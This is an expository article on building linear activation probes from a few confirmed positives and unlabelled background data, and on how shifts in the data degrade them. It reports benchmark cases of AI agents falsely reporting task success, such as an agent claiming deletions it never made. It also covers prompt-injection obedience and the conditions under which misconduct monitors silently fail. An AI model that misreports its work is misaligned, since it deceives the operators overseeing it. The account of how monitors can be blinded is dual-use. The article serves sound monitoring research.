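# Finding concept directions in neural network activations from a few positive examples when the background changes

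## Concept directions and the problem of few examples

A neural network processes an input through a sequence of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers. In a language model of moderate size, the list has a few thousand entries for each token (a word or a piece of one). This list, treated as a vector, is the network's *activation* at that layer. Activations can contain information that the output does not, and researchers have built simple detectors to read it. Each detector takes an activation and returns one number, which should be high when a given concept is present, such as stripes in a photograph or dishonesty in an answer.

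A language model that works as an agent carries out tasks with software tools and reports back, and its reports can be false. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark that puts such agents under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its query quota during an email clean-up, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. An operator might want a detector for false reports of success, but may have only three confirmed cases and a million unchecked activations from ordinary use. It is hard to build a usable detector from such unequal sets, and to know whether it still works after ordinary use changes.

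### Concepts as directions

Most of these detectors assume the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction, so that activations with more of the concept lie further along it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trace this idea from small networks of the 1980s to large language models. Their history includes the word vectors of 2013, where the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". They also repeat an explanation, which others have tested in synthetic settings, of why a network might represent truth. True and false statements each tend to appear near others of their kind, so a network can predict text better by tracking which kind it is reading.

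*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) tests directions for 1,036 pairs of a concept and its opposite, such as honesty and deception. Language models wrote matched stories for each pair, and the researchers subtracted the mean activation for one set of stories from the mean for the other. For every pair, the resulting direction turned up at least one verified example in real chats or web pages. This is good evidence that directions work for many concepts a person can name, which is a weaker claim than the general hypothesis.

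Their results on small samples matter more for the operator with three cases. With only eight stories on each side, the direction for the median concept ranked a random unseen story about the concept above a random one about its opposite 81 to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Yet two directions that they fitted to separate sets of eight stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. So a handful of examples can give a direction that detects the concept well but is still far from the one that more data would give.

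### From a direction to a detector

The arithmetic is short. Write $x$ for an activation and $w$ for a vector of weights with as many entries. The score is their dot product,

$$w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d,$$

which measures how far $x$ extends along $w$, multiplied by the length of $w$. The vector $w$ is the *detecting direction*. To turn the score into a decision, the operator picks a *threshold* and raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds it. Nothing else happens when the detector runs.

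Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built a detector of this sort for breaches of written rules. They used about ten pairs of texts. In each pair, one text kept a rule and the other broke it. They averaged the activations for each kind of text and took the normalised difference between the two averages as the direction. They set the threshold using a separate set of labelled texts. Either the direction or the threshold can be wrong while the other is right.

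The detecting direction must also be chosen. The *concept offset*, written $s$, is the mean activation of the positives minus the mean of the background. The *difference of means* detector uses the estimated offset as its detecting direction, which is an obvious choice and often works decently. But if the three confirmed false reports happen to be long, the estimated offset points partly along the length direction. Because honest reports vary a great deal in length, the detector then gives high scores to the long ones. A detecting direction tilted away from the length direction would do better, even though it is no longer parallel to the offset. The background shows which directions vary like this, and one way to use that information is to fix the response to the concept and minimise the variance of the response to everything else.

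### Concept activation vectors

The best-known early version of the method comes from image classification. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wanted to explain a trained network in terms that a person would use, such as how much stripes matter when it labels a picture "zebra". They defined a concept by a set of example pictures. They ran these and a set of random pictures through the network, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the vector perpendicular to it is the *concept activation vector*. They then calculated the share of zebra pictures for which a small step along that vector would raise the network's score for "zebra".

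Thirty pictures per concept were enough to show that arms mattered to the network's classification of dumbbells. However, Kim and colleagues pointed out that their method also yields a vector for a random set of pictures. They therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, against fresh random pictures, and kept a concept only if its measured influence differed consistently from one half. The vectors could also reflect things that often appear with a concept. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

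Almost any set of examples yields a vector, partly because a layer has far more dimensions than there are examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted classifiers for 148 visual concepts with 50 positive and 50 negative pictures each, and every classifier separated its training pictures perfectly. A perfect fit to so few examples is therefore almost no evidence that a classifier has found the concept. They then trained a second classifier for each concept on pictures that lacked the concept but that the first classifier had mistaken for it. The second classifiers reached 74% accuracy on new pictures, compared with 81% for the first. A classifier that seems to detect a concept may therefore be detecting mostly its usual surroundings. Accuracy also cannot show whether a direction locates the concept inside the network.

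### A few positives and an unlabelled background

The operator has a few *positive examples*, perhaps one to ten, each of which somebody has confirmed. The operator also has a large *background*, the pool of unlabelled activations against which the concept must stand out, but no labelled negatives. The background is mostly negative, though it may contain some false reports that nobody noticed.

Ordinary probing trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read activations using labelled positives and negatives, such as the 50 of each used by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues. Anomaly detection starts with no positives and flags whatever lies far from the background. It would flag a false report if false reports happened to be unusual, but it would also flag the first honest report in Finnish. The few positive examples show which kind of unusual report matters. The random pictures used by Kim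 and colleagues are fairly close to an unlabelled background, since nobody needed to check each one for stripes, although their classifier treated all of them as negatives.

Positives are scarce for two reasons, and both apply to the agent example. First, misconduct can be rare, even on tasks designed to provoke it. Among the runs on which its judges reached a verdict, *AgentDecept* reports deception in 7 of 405 for GPT-6 Astra and none of 472 for Claude Opus 5, although it reports 114 of 459 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Second, confirming misconduct takes work, because somebody has to compare the agent's report with the record of what it did. For two subtler kinds of deception, *AgentDecept* had so few real positives that it used another model to write some. Background activations are easier to collect, because the network computes them anyway and nobody has to check them.

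Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, call this the "few vs. thousands" regime and add that positive examples may be scarce because a model misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught. In their main comparisons, they trained detectors on as few as one positive example alongside 1,750 legitimate emails or 340 honest answers. Their negative examples were labeled, which made their problem somewhat easier than the operator's.

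### Good rankings and useless thresholds

Two measures recur in this literature. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also AUROC) is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, stresses that this definition contains no threshold. *Recall at a fixed false-positive rate* is the share of positives that score above a threshold set so that a fixed share of negatives, say 1%, exceed it.

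A detector can have a high AUC but low recall at a low false-positive rate. Suppose the scores of honest reports follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of false reports follow the same curve with mean 2. The AUC is 0.92. A 1% false-positive rate requires a threshold of 2.33, which is above the average score of false reports, so recall is only 37%. If 100 out of 100,000 reports are false, the detector finds 37 of them and raises 999 false alarms. The AUC averages over all pairs of honest and false reports, but the threshold depends on the top 1% of honest scores, where a few odd but honest reports can largely determine it.

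Real detectors behave in the same way. In *AgentDecept*, a detector for falsified reports reached an AUC of 0.979 on 37 positive and 295 negative runs. It flagged 7 of the 37 positive runs at a 1% false-positive rate, 21 at 2%, and all of them at 5%. These figures slightly overstate its performance, because the false-positive rate is per conversation turn, and a long run has many turns that could each trigger a false alarm.

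Gao gives a starker example, a detector meant to predict whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Its AUC was 0.922, but at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Gao counted an alarm on any of ten attempts at the same task as one alarm, which raises the threshold, and 38 cases was just short of the number fixed beforehand as sufficient.

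The background helps a good deal with setting thresholds, because estimating the upper end of the honest scores takes many examples. Gao calculates that being 95% confident of a false-alarm rate below 5% takes at least 59 independent negatives, and the same formula gives 299 for a rate below 1%. A large background easily meets that requirement. However, it is unlabelled, so a threshold that 1% of it exceeds sets the combined rate of true and false alarms. The difference between this and the false-alarm rate is negligible while positives are very rare. But if 2% of the background were unrecognised false reports and the detector ranked them all on top, a threshold at the top 1% would miss half of them and raise no false alarms.

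### Three changes between fitting and use

All of this assumes that the detector meets the same kind of data in use as in fitting. That can fail in three ways.

- The background's mean moves. The agent gets customers who write in another language, say, and every activation shifts by about the same amount.
- The background's covariance changes, meaning how much activations vary along each direction and which directions vary together. The new customers set more varied errands, and the reports now differ in ways that they hardly did before.
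- The network represents the concept itself differently, so that false reports no longer differ from honest ones along the old offset.

The invented detector, with its threshold left at 2.33, shows how differently these play out.

| Change after fitting | AUC | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 0.92 | 9% | 75% |
| The spread of all scores doubles | 0.76 | 12% | 44% |
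| False reports score like honest ones | 0.50 | 1% | 1% |

The shift in the mean doesn't change the ranking, because the positives and background moved together, and a new threshold corrects for it. If the background had moved towards the positives while they stayed in place, the ranking would have become worse too. Greater spread along the detecting direction makes the ranking worse. Changing the threshold can't fix this, but using a different direction might.

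Sadhu and colleagues found effects similar to those of a shifted mean. They fitted a direction and a threshold in each of 20 regulatory fields and tested them in the other 19. The average AUC barely fell, from 0.952 in the original field to 0.943 in the others. Thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate gave a median rate of 7% in the other fields, but more than 25% in the worst 5% of transfers.

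In other cases the ranking itself got worse. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five detectors of harmful requests had AUCs between 0.996 and 0.999 on a broad test. On a set that paired each harmful request with a closely matched harmless one, the AUCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860, and at the old thresholds the detectors flagged at least 48 of the 70 harmless requests. The comparison does not show whether a changed covariance or something else caused the drop.

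Lampinen and colleagues directly demonstrated the case where the concept changes. They fitted a direction for factual correctness in Gemma 3, a Google language model, using general yes-or-no questions. Then they replayed conversations in which a chatbot comes to claim consciousness or divinity. The direction still separated right answers from wrong ones on basic science questions, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's own topic, scoring the wrong answers as more factual. A detector that reverses in this way has an AUC below 0.5 on those questions.

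The operator would have trouble noticing the failure in the last row of the table. The honest reports score exactly as before and the alarm rate stays at 1%, so the operator would need new confirmed positives to discover that the detector had stopped working. A moved mean or a wider spread, by contrast, shows up in fresh background scores because it changes the alarm rate.

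## Deriving the detector from a response constraint

To derive the *constrained minimum-variance detector*, we fix its response to the concept and minimise the variance of its response to everything else. Engineers first used this method, which they call *beamforming*, to pick one signal out of many readings from radar, sonar and seismic sensors.

### Minimising the background variance

Write $m$ for the mean of the background and $\Sigma$ for its covariance, a square table with one row and one column for every entry of the activation. The diagonal holds the variance of each entry. The other cells hold the covariances, which are positive where two entries tend to rise together. The operator subtracts $m$ from each activation before scoring it, so the score is $w^\top(x-m)$, where $w^\top$ is shorthand for taking the dot product with $w$. Background scores then have mean zero and variance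 $w^\top\Sigma w$, and false reports score $w^\top s$ on average. The problem is to

$$\text{minimise } w^\top\Sigma w \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top s=1.$$

The condition $w^\top s=1$ is the *response constraint*. Without it the answer would be $w=0$, which gives every activation the same score and is useless. Wittevrongel and Van Hulle (2017), in *Spatiotemporal Beamforming*, make this point about brain recordings, where they use the method to work out which item on a screen a person is looking at. They solve the problem with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for minimising one quantity while holding another constant. Call the multiplier $\nu$ and form

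$$w^\top\Sigma w-2\nu\,(w^\top s-1).$$

At the minimum the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero, which gives $\Sigma w=\nu s$, or $w=\nu\,\Sigma^{-1}s$. Putting this into the constraint gives $\nu=1/(s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s)$, and therefore

$$w=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}s}{s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s}.$$

This $w$ minimizes the variance. Any other vector that meets the constraint has the form $w+v$ with $v^\top s=0$, and its variance is $w^\top\Sigma w+2v^\top\Sigma w+v^\top\Sigma v$. The middle term is zero because $\Sigma w$ is a multiple of $s$, and the last term is never negative.

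The smallest variance works out at $1/(s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s)$. Define the *separation* as the average difference in score between positives and background, divided by the standard deviation of the background scores. For this detector it is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/(s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s)}}=\sqrt{s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s}.$$

If both sets of scores follow normal curves with equal variance, the separation also determines the AUC. The difference between a random positive score and a random background score has a standard deviation $\sqrt2$ times that of a single score, so the AUC is $\Phi(\text{separation}/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal curve below $z$. A separation of 2 gives 0.92, as in the earlier example.

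### An example with two entries

Suppose activations have only two entries. The first varies a lot among honest reports, perhaps because it follows their length, and has variance 9. The second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. False reports are higher by 1 on both:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad s=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Difference of means uses $w=(1,1)$. False reports score 2 higher on average, and the background variance is $9+1=10$, so the separation is $2/\sqrt{10}=0.63$ and the AUC is 0.67.

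For the constrained detector, $\Sigma^{-1}s=(1/9,\,1)$ and $s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s=10/9$, which gives $w=(0.1,\,0.9)$. The average response is $0.1+0.9=1$, as the constraint requires. The background variance is $9(0.1)^2+(0.9)^2=0.9$, so the separation is $1/\sqrt{0.9}=1.05$ and the AUC is 0.77. The improvement comes from putting most of the weight on the entry where honest reports hardly differ. The noisy entry keeps some weight because it contains a little evidence.

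The value 1 in the constraint sets the unit of the score and has no effect on the ranking. If the operator asked for an average response of 5, the weights would become $(0.5,\,4.5)$, and every score and the threshold would be five times as large. A score of 1 means that the activation extends as far along the detecting direction as the average false report does, but 15% of the background in this example scores above 1.

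Astronomers use the same formula, called the matched filter, to measure how bright a faint source is. In the same way, the score estimates how much of the offset an activation contains. If an activation contains $a$ times the offset plus background noise, its expected score is $a$. *Beyond the BLUE I* (2026) describes the filter as the linear estimator with the lowest variance among those that are unbiased, or right on average. If the noise is normally distributed, no unbiased estimator, linear or nonlinear, has a lower variance, but a nonlinear one may do better with other noise.

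Subtracting the background mean first is important. Analysts use a detector called *constrained energy minimisation* to find a few pixels of a known material in satellite images with hundreds of colour bands. *Self-Supervised Spectral Matching Network for Hyperspectral Target Detection* (Yao, Yuan and Jiang, 2021) makes a first rough split of an image with a version that does not subtract the mean. This version requires the known pixel to score 1 and minimises the average squared score over all pixels. That average is the variance plus the square of the mean score, so the weights are chosen partly to bring the mean score near zero, which is unnecessary because a threshold can account for the mean. If the background mean in the example is $(0,10)$, the raw average of the false reports is $(1,11)$, the weights are proportional to $(0.111,\,0.109)$, and the separation falls from 1.05 to 0.63,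 about what difference of means achieves.

### The same direction as Fisher's discriminant

Statisticians arrive at this direction from a different starting point. Ronald Fisher wanted the combination of measurements that best separates two groups, and *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* (2023) gives his criterion as a squared mean divided by a variance. In the notation used here it is

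$$J(w)=\frac{(w^\top s)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w},$$

the square of the separation. Doubling $w$ multiplies the top and the bottom by four and leaves $J$ alone. This is why *Sparse quadratic classification rules via linear dimension reduction* (2017) can write the solution as $c\,\Sigma^{-1}s$ for any non-zero $c$. Since the length of $w$ makes no difference, choose the length for which $w^\top s=1$. The top of the fraction is then 1, and maximising $J$ is the same as minimising $w^\top\Sigma w$. So the constrained detector is Fisher's discriminant with a particular length. Madani, Lisser and Toffano (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linearly Constrained Minimum Variance Beamforming Under Steering-Vector Mismatch*, give the equivalent argument for sensor arrays, where the ratio is signal power to noise power.

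*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) notes that if positives and negatives both follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no score, linear or otherwise, has a higher AUC than Fisher's discriminant. Real activations may not meet these conditions. False reports may vary in their own way, and Fisher's method accounts for this by using the covariances of both groups. The operator cannot estimate a covariance from three cases and has to use the background's, but this may not reduce performance much. In *Minimally Informed Linear Discriminant Analysis*, Heintz, Francart and Bertrand (2023) weight each group's covariance by the group's share of the data, so when positives are rare, nearly all the weight goes to the background. They found no noteworthy difference in performance between this weighting and weighting the groups equally.

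Heintz and colleagues also deal with the fact that the pool is unlabelled. Let a share $q$ of it be positive, let $\Sigma_W$ be the average covariance within the two groups (weighted by their shares), and let $s$ for the moment be the difference between the group means. The covariance of the whole pool is

$$\Sigma_{\text{pool}}=\Sigma_W+q(1-q)\,ss^\top,$$

where $ss^\top$ is the table of all products of two entries of $s$. The extra term adds variance along the offset, which looks like trouble, since the method avoids directions with high variance. But multiply the pool's covariance by the ideal direction $\Sigma_W^{-1}s$:

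$$\Sigma_{\text{pool}}\,\Sigma_W^{-1}s=\bigl(1+q(1-q)\,s^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}s\bigr)\,s.$$

The result is a multiple of $s$, so $\Sigma_{\text{pool}}^{-1}s$ is parallel to $\Sigma_W^{-1}s$ and the unlabelled pool gives the right direction. If 2% of the pool in the example were false reports, its covariance would have 9.0196 and 1.0196 on the diagonal and 0.0196 elsewhere, and the weights would still be in the ratio 1 to 9. Measuring the offset from the mean of the pool instead of the mean of the honest reports multiplies its length by $1-q$ and leaves its direction unchanged. Unrecognised positives can still be a real problem if the offset is estimated inaccurately, because the cancellation depends on it.

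So Heintz and colleagues can compute Fisher's direction using only unlabelled data and the direction of the offset. The operator estimates the offset's direction from the confirmed cases and gets the rest from the background.

### Between the full correction and difference of means

If the background has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and no correlations, then $\Sigma=\sigma^2I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula reduces to $w=s/(s^\top s)$, which is the difference of means rescaled. Difference of means is therefore the best linear detector for this kind of background. For other backgrounds it is generally worse than the best detector, because it ignores correlations and differences in variance between directions.

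Sadeghi and Becker connect the two detectors through a family of directions

$$w_\lambda\;\propto\;(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}s.$$

A small $\lambda$ gives nearly the full correction for covariance, and a very large one gives nearly the same result as difference of means. Adding $\lambda$ is a form of *shrinkage*, which pulls an estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix. They measure $\lambda$ relative to the average variance per entry, because that average differs widely between models. It was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. In the two-entry example the average is 5. Setting $\lambda=5$ there gives weights in the ratio 3 to 7 and a separation of 0.88, compared with 0.63 for difference of means and 1.05 for the full correction.

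Shrinkage reduces separation when $\Sigma$ is exact, but an estimate of $\Sigma$ may have no inverse without it. This happens whenever there are fewer examples than entries in an activation, as in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. In that case, as $\lambda$ goes to zero, the direction approaches the part of the offset that lies outside all the variation seen within the two groups, rather than Fisher's discriminant. The examples used for fitting have no spread within each group along that direction, so the separation looks infinite, but this is no more informative than the perfect training scores of the classifiers in *Probing the Probes*. A background of a million activations avoids this problem if the activations vary in every direction, since they far outnumber the few thousand entries, but it doesn't improve an offset estimated from three cases.

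The correction can turn the direction a long way. In the example, the cosine between the two detecting directions is 0.78. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) looks for directions that predict whether a language model will follow its system instructions or the user when they conflict. There, the difference of means and the covariance-corrected direction were almost perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.022 across layers. A covariance matrix can only turn a vector that far if its largest variance is more than 8,000 times its smallest. Part of that ratio may be estimation error, because covariances estimated from limited data exaggerate the gap between the largest and smallest variances.

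A detecting direction $w$ that differs so much from the offset $s$ shouldn't be read as showing how the concept shifts the activations. Multiplying $w$ by the covariance recovers the direction of that shift, since $\Sigma w$ is parallel to $s$. In the example, $\Sigma w=(0.9,0.9)$, so false reports differ equally in both entries, although $w=(0.1,0.9)$ might suggest that they differ mainly in the second.

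### Several constraints

The operator may want to set the response to more than one vector. Put the vectors in the columns of a matrix $C$ and the required scores in a list $f$. The problem becomes

$$\text{minimise } w^\top\Sigma w\quad\text{subject to}\quad C^\top w=f.$$

There is now one multiplier per constraint, and the same steps as before lead to

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}C\,(C^\top\Sigma^{-1}C)^{-1}f,$$

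with variance $f^\top(C^\top\Sigma^{-1}C)^{-1}f$. With the single column $s$ and the single score 1, this is the earlier formula. The inverses exist if the background varies in every direction and no column of $C$ is a combination of the others.

Constraints of this kind can also suppress an unwanted signal. *Rate-Distributed Spatial Filtering Based Noise Reduction in Wireless Acoustic Sensor Networks* (2017) describes microphone networks in which some constraints preserve a voice and others set the response to an interfering source to zero. The operator could suppress the effect of report length in the same way. Requiring a score of 1 for $(1,1)$ and 0 for $(1,0)$ leaves only $w=(0,1)$, with a separation of 1. The separation is slightly worse than 1.05, but it no longer depends on how much report lengths vary.

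The constraints can instead require each confirmed false report to score exactly 1, but this can make the detector much worse. Suppose two such reports lie at $(1,2)$ and $(1,0)$ after subtracting the background mean. Their average is the true offset, and they differ in the second entry only through ordinary variation. The only weights that give both a score of 1 are $(1,0)$, which use only the noisy entry, so the separation drops to 0.33. Requiring equal scores forces the detector to ignore the direction in which the two examples differ, which here is the useful one. Adding constraints can only narrow the choice of weights, so the minimum variance can never fall.

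Yao and colleagues avoid this by fitting a separate detector to each known target and averaging the scores, so that the result depends less on any one target. For the two false reports, this gives weights of about $(0.51,\,0.24)$ and a separation of 0.49. Averaging the examples first and fitting one detector gives the full 1.05. Averaging detectors does worse because each is scaled to give its own example a score of 1. The example at $(1,0)$ stands out less from the background, so its detector needs larger weights and contributes too much to the average. The value in the constraint doesn't affect a single detector's ranking, but it does affect the ranking when several detectors are combined.

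### Three shifts in the same example

With the single constraint and $w=(0.1,0.9)$, if the operator wanted 1% of honest reports to exceed the threshold, a standard deviation of 0.95 would put it at 2.21. This threshold catches 10% of false reports, which is poor, but the example is only meant to show what changes.

The first change is to the covariance. New customers set tasks that all need reports of about the same length, but the reports vary more in other ways, so the variances become 1 and 9. The old weights now weight the noisier entry most heavily. The variance of the scores rises to $(0.1)^2+9(0.9)^2=7.3$, the separation falls to 0.37, and the AUC falls to 0.60. Difference of means still has a separation of 0.63, because the two variances still add up to 10. At the old threshold, the constrained detector raises an alarm on 21% of honest reports.

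To refit the detector, the operator re-estimates $\Sigma$ from new unlabelled activations and keeps the old offset. The weights become $(0.9,0.1)$, and the separation returns to exactly its old value of 1.05 only because the two variances have swapped. If both variances had doubled, the old weights would still be the best, and no refitting could raise the separation above 0.75. A change in covariance can also reduce the separation more for difference of means than for the constrained detector. If the variance of the first entry rises from 9 to 25 while the second stays at 1, the separation falls to 0.39 for difference of means but only to 0.97 for the old constrained detector.

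Refitting can be continuous. *Cognitive Workload of Tugboat Captains in Realistic Scenarios* updates a beamformer for brain recordings without labels, by mixing the covariance of each new window of data into a running estimate:

$$\Sigma_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\Sigma_{\text{window}}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the detector adapt faster, but the estimate then rests on less data. With $\alpha=0.05$, and ignoring sampling error, the two-entry detector would have a separation of 0.64 at 14 windows after the change and 1.02 at 45 windows.

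The new estimate also has to describe the activations the detector will be used on. Suppose half of the customers are of the old kind and half of the new, with the same mean. The pooled variances are 5 and 5, so the constrained detector becomes difference of means. Its separation is 0.63 on both groups, whereas a detector fitted to either group would reach 1.05 on that group. *Beyond the BLUE I* describes the same problem in astronomy, where the noise covariance varies from image to image and a filter has to use an average.

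If the mean of the background moves by $(0,1)$ instead, and the false reports move with it, every score rises by 0.9. At the old threshold, 8% of honest reports and 37% of false ones then raise an alarm. The ranking stays the same, as in the earlier example of a moved mean. *Adaptive LDA Classifier Enhances Real-Time Control of an EEG Brain–Computer Interface*, which covers a system that decodes imagined syllables, gives formulas in which the weights depend on the difference between the two group means and only the threshold depends on their sum. The shift cancels in the difference, so only the threshold has to change. Subtracting the new background mean has the same effect as raising the threshold by 0.9.

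The last case keeps the background fixed and changes the concept offset to $(1,0)$. The average response to false reports drops from 1 to 0.1, the separation to 0.11 and the AUC to 0.53. Madani and colleagues treat this as a mismatch $\delta$ between the vector in the constraint and the real one, so the real response is $1+w^\top\delta$. Here $\delta=(0,-1)$, which gives $1-0.9=0.1$. The constraint still holds exactly for the old offset, but the detector now catches only about 1% of false reports, the same as its false-alarm rate. Estimating $\Sigma$ again gives the same variances, 9 and 1, and therefore the same weights.

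The table gives the separation in each case, with the AUC in brackets. The last column shows results for the constrained detector refitted with a new mean and covariance but the old offset.

| Situation | Difference of means | Shrinkage, $\lambda=5$ | Constrained, old fit | Constrained, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 (0.67) | 0.88 (0.73) | 1.05 (0.77) | 1.05 (0.77) |
| All means move by (0,1) | 0.63 (0.67) | 0.88 (0.73) | 1.05 (0.77) | 1.05 (0.77) |
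| Variances become 1 and 9 | 0.63 (0.67) | 0.47 (0.63) | 0.37 (0.60) | 1.05 (0.77) |
| Offset becomes (1,0) | 0.32 (0.59) | 0.26 (0.57) | 0.11 (0.53) | 0.11 (0.53) |

### What unlabelled data can repair

The detector depends on the background's mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and on the offset $s$, which describes how false reports differ from the background. If $s$ stays the same, unlabelled data is enough to correct for shifts in $m$ and $\Sigma$, because both can be re-estimated from any large sample of the new background. An unlabelled sample provides almost no information about $s$, because nobody has identified the false reports in it.

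"Almost" is needed because the positives in a pool leave a trace. Heintz and colleagues show how to find the offset from this trace when the covariance within the groups is available. They use that covariance to *whiten* the data, rescaling it so that each group has variance 1 in every direction. The pool then has extra variance only in the direction of the rescaled offset. If half the pool in the example were false reports, the variance in that direction would be 1.28, which is easy to detect. If one report in a thousand were false, it would be 1.001. That excess of 0.001 is smaller than the sampling error of a variance, which is about 0.0014 even with a million activations. A small change in the background's own covariance would also hide the trace.

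The repair for a moved mean also depends on an assumption that the operator cannot check with unlabelled data. Suppose the background moves by $(0,1)$ but false reports stay where they were. The offset is the difference between the two, so it becomes $(1,1)-(0,1)=(1,0)$, which is the shift in the last row of the table. With false reports this rare, the unlabelled activations look the same whether or not the false reports moved, so the operator must choose without knowing between keeping the old offset and recomputing it from the stored positives and the new mean. Recomputing gives a separation of 0.33 in either case, while keeping the old offset gives 1.05 if the false reports moved with the background and 0.11 if they did not.

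Ten new confirmed positives might be enough to settle the question. False reports should average 1 under the old offset and 0.1 under the new one. If their scores vary as much as the background's, the average of ten has a standard error of 0.3, so the two possibilities are three standard errors apart.

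## What theory says can be learned from positives and unlabelled data

In 1987 the computer scientist Natarajan showed that, even with many positives, a learner without background data cannot learn a concept as simple as a half-plane, which is everything on one side of a straight line. A linear detector with a threshold is the same kind of rule in more dimensions, because it flags everything on one side of a flat surface.

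### Why positives alone are not enough

"Learning" here means that for any chosen error level, some fixed number of examples is enough to get below it with high probability, however the inputs are distributed. Natarajan considered programs that must output a half-plane and must never raise a false alarm. Without either restriction, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) show in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* that a class of rules is learnable from positives alone exactly when the intersections of its rules have a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of points that a class can split in every possible way. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, but they are not learnable from positives alone because they intersect in polygons, and a polygon can pick out any subset of the points on a circle, however many there are.

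Suppose 1,000 points lie on a circle, so a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. One point is negative and accounts for half of all inputs, while the other 999 are positive and share the other half equally. A program that has seen 50 of the positives cannot tell which of the remaining 950 points is negative. Calling them all positive gives an error rate of 50%, and calling them all negative gives 47.5%, because it wrongly rejects 949 positives. Calling some positive and the rest negative does no better than 47.5% on average.

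With ten unlabelled inputs, a learner can be almost certain which point is negative, because that point will turn up about five times among them and never among the positives. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, describe a general method from 2002 that works this way. It considers only the rules that accept every known positive and picks the one that accepts the fewest unlabelled inputs.

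A strong assumption about the data can replace the unlabelled pool. *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2024) gives an efficient way to learn a half-space from positives alone if all inputs together follow a normal distribution, even an unknown one. The operator already has a pool, so has little reason to rely on this assumption.

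### A correct ranking without the share of positives

The obvious way to use the unlabelled pool is to train a classifier to tell known positives from the activations in the pool. In 2008 Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed that this classifier ranks inputs correctly if the known positives are a random draw from all positives, even though it treats the hidden positives in the pool as negatives. This *random-draw assumption* is usually called "selected completely at random".

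Write $p_+(x)$ for the density of positives at $x$, $p(x)$ for the density of the pool, and $\alpha$ for the share of positives in the pool. With $n$ known positives and $N$ unlabelled activations, an ideal classifier gives the odds

$$\text{odds}(x)=\frac{n\,p_+(x)}{N\,p(x)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the chance that $x$ is positive is

$$P(\text{positive}\mid x)=\frac{\alpha\,p_+(x)}{p(x)}=\alpha\,\frac{N}{n}\,\text{odds}(x).$$

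The factor $\alpha N/n$ is the same for every input, so both quantities rank inputs the same way. If positives and negatives follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the constrained minimum-variance detector also gives this ranking, and the operator can skip the classifier.

Choosing a threshold, however, also requires knowing what share of the pool is false. Suppose a classifier is trained to separate three confirmed false reports from a million unlabelled ones, and it gives a new report odds of 0.0015 of belonging to the confirmed set. Then $p_+(x)/p(x)$ is 500, meaning that such reports are 500 times as common among false reports as in the pool. With this same output, the report has a 50% chance of being false if 0.1% of the pool is false, but only a 10% chance if the share is 0.02%.

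The ratio limits how large the share $\alpha$ can be. No probability can exceed 1, so a ratio of 500 means that $\alpha$ is at most 0.2%. If some kind of report is always false, the ratio for that kind equals $1/\alpha$, which gives the share exactly. Most methods for estimating the share assume something like this. Mansouri and Ben-David list Elkan and Noto among those who assume that positives and negatives do not overlap, whereas Acharya and Sanghavi (2024), in *Contrastive Approach to Prior Free Positive Unlabeled Learning*, say that Elkan and Noto treat the share as known. Acharya and Sanghavi add that even with the right share, methods that use it can do badly with few labelled positives, because their estimates vary too much. Three positives are too few to find the highest value of a density ratio in thousands of dimensions.

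The operator can sometimes set a threshold without knowing what share of the pool is false reports. If the staff can check 1,000 reports out of a million, the threshold is the score that 0.1% of the pool exceeds. But the share affects how many of those 1,000 alarms are correct. If the detector catches 60% of false reports, 600 of the alarms are correct when the share is 0.1%, and only 300 when it is 0.05%. Checking a random hundred of the alarms would distinguish these two cases and also produce some new positives.

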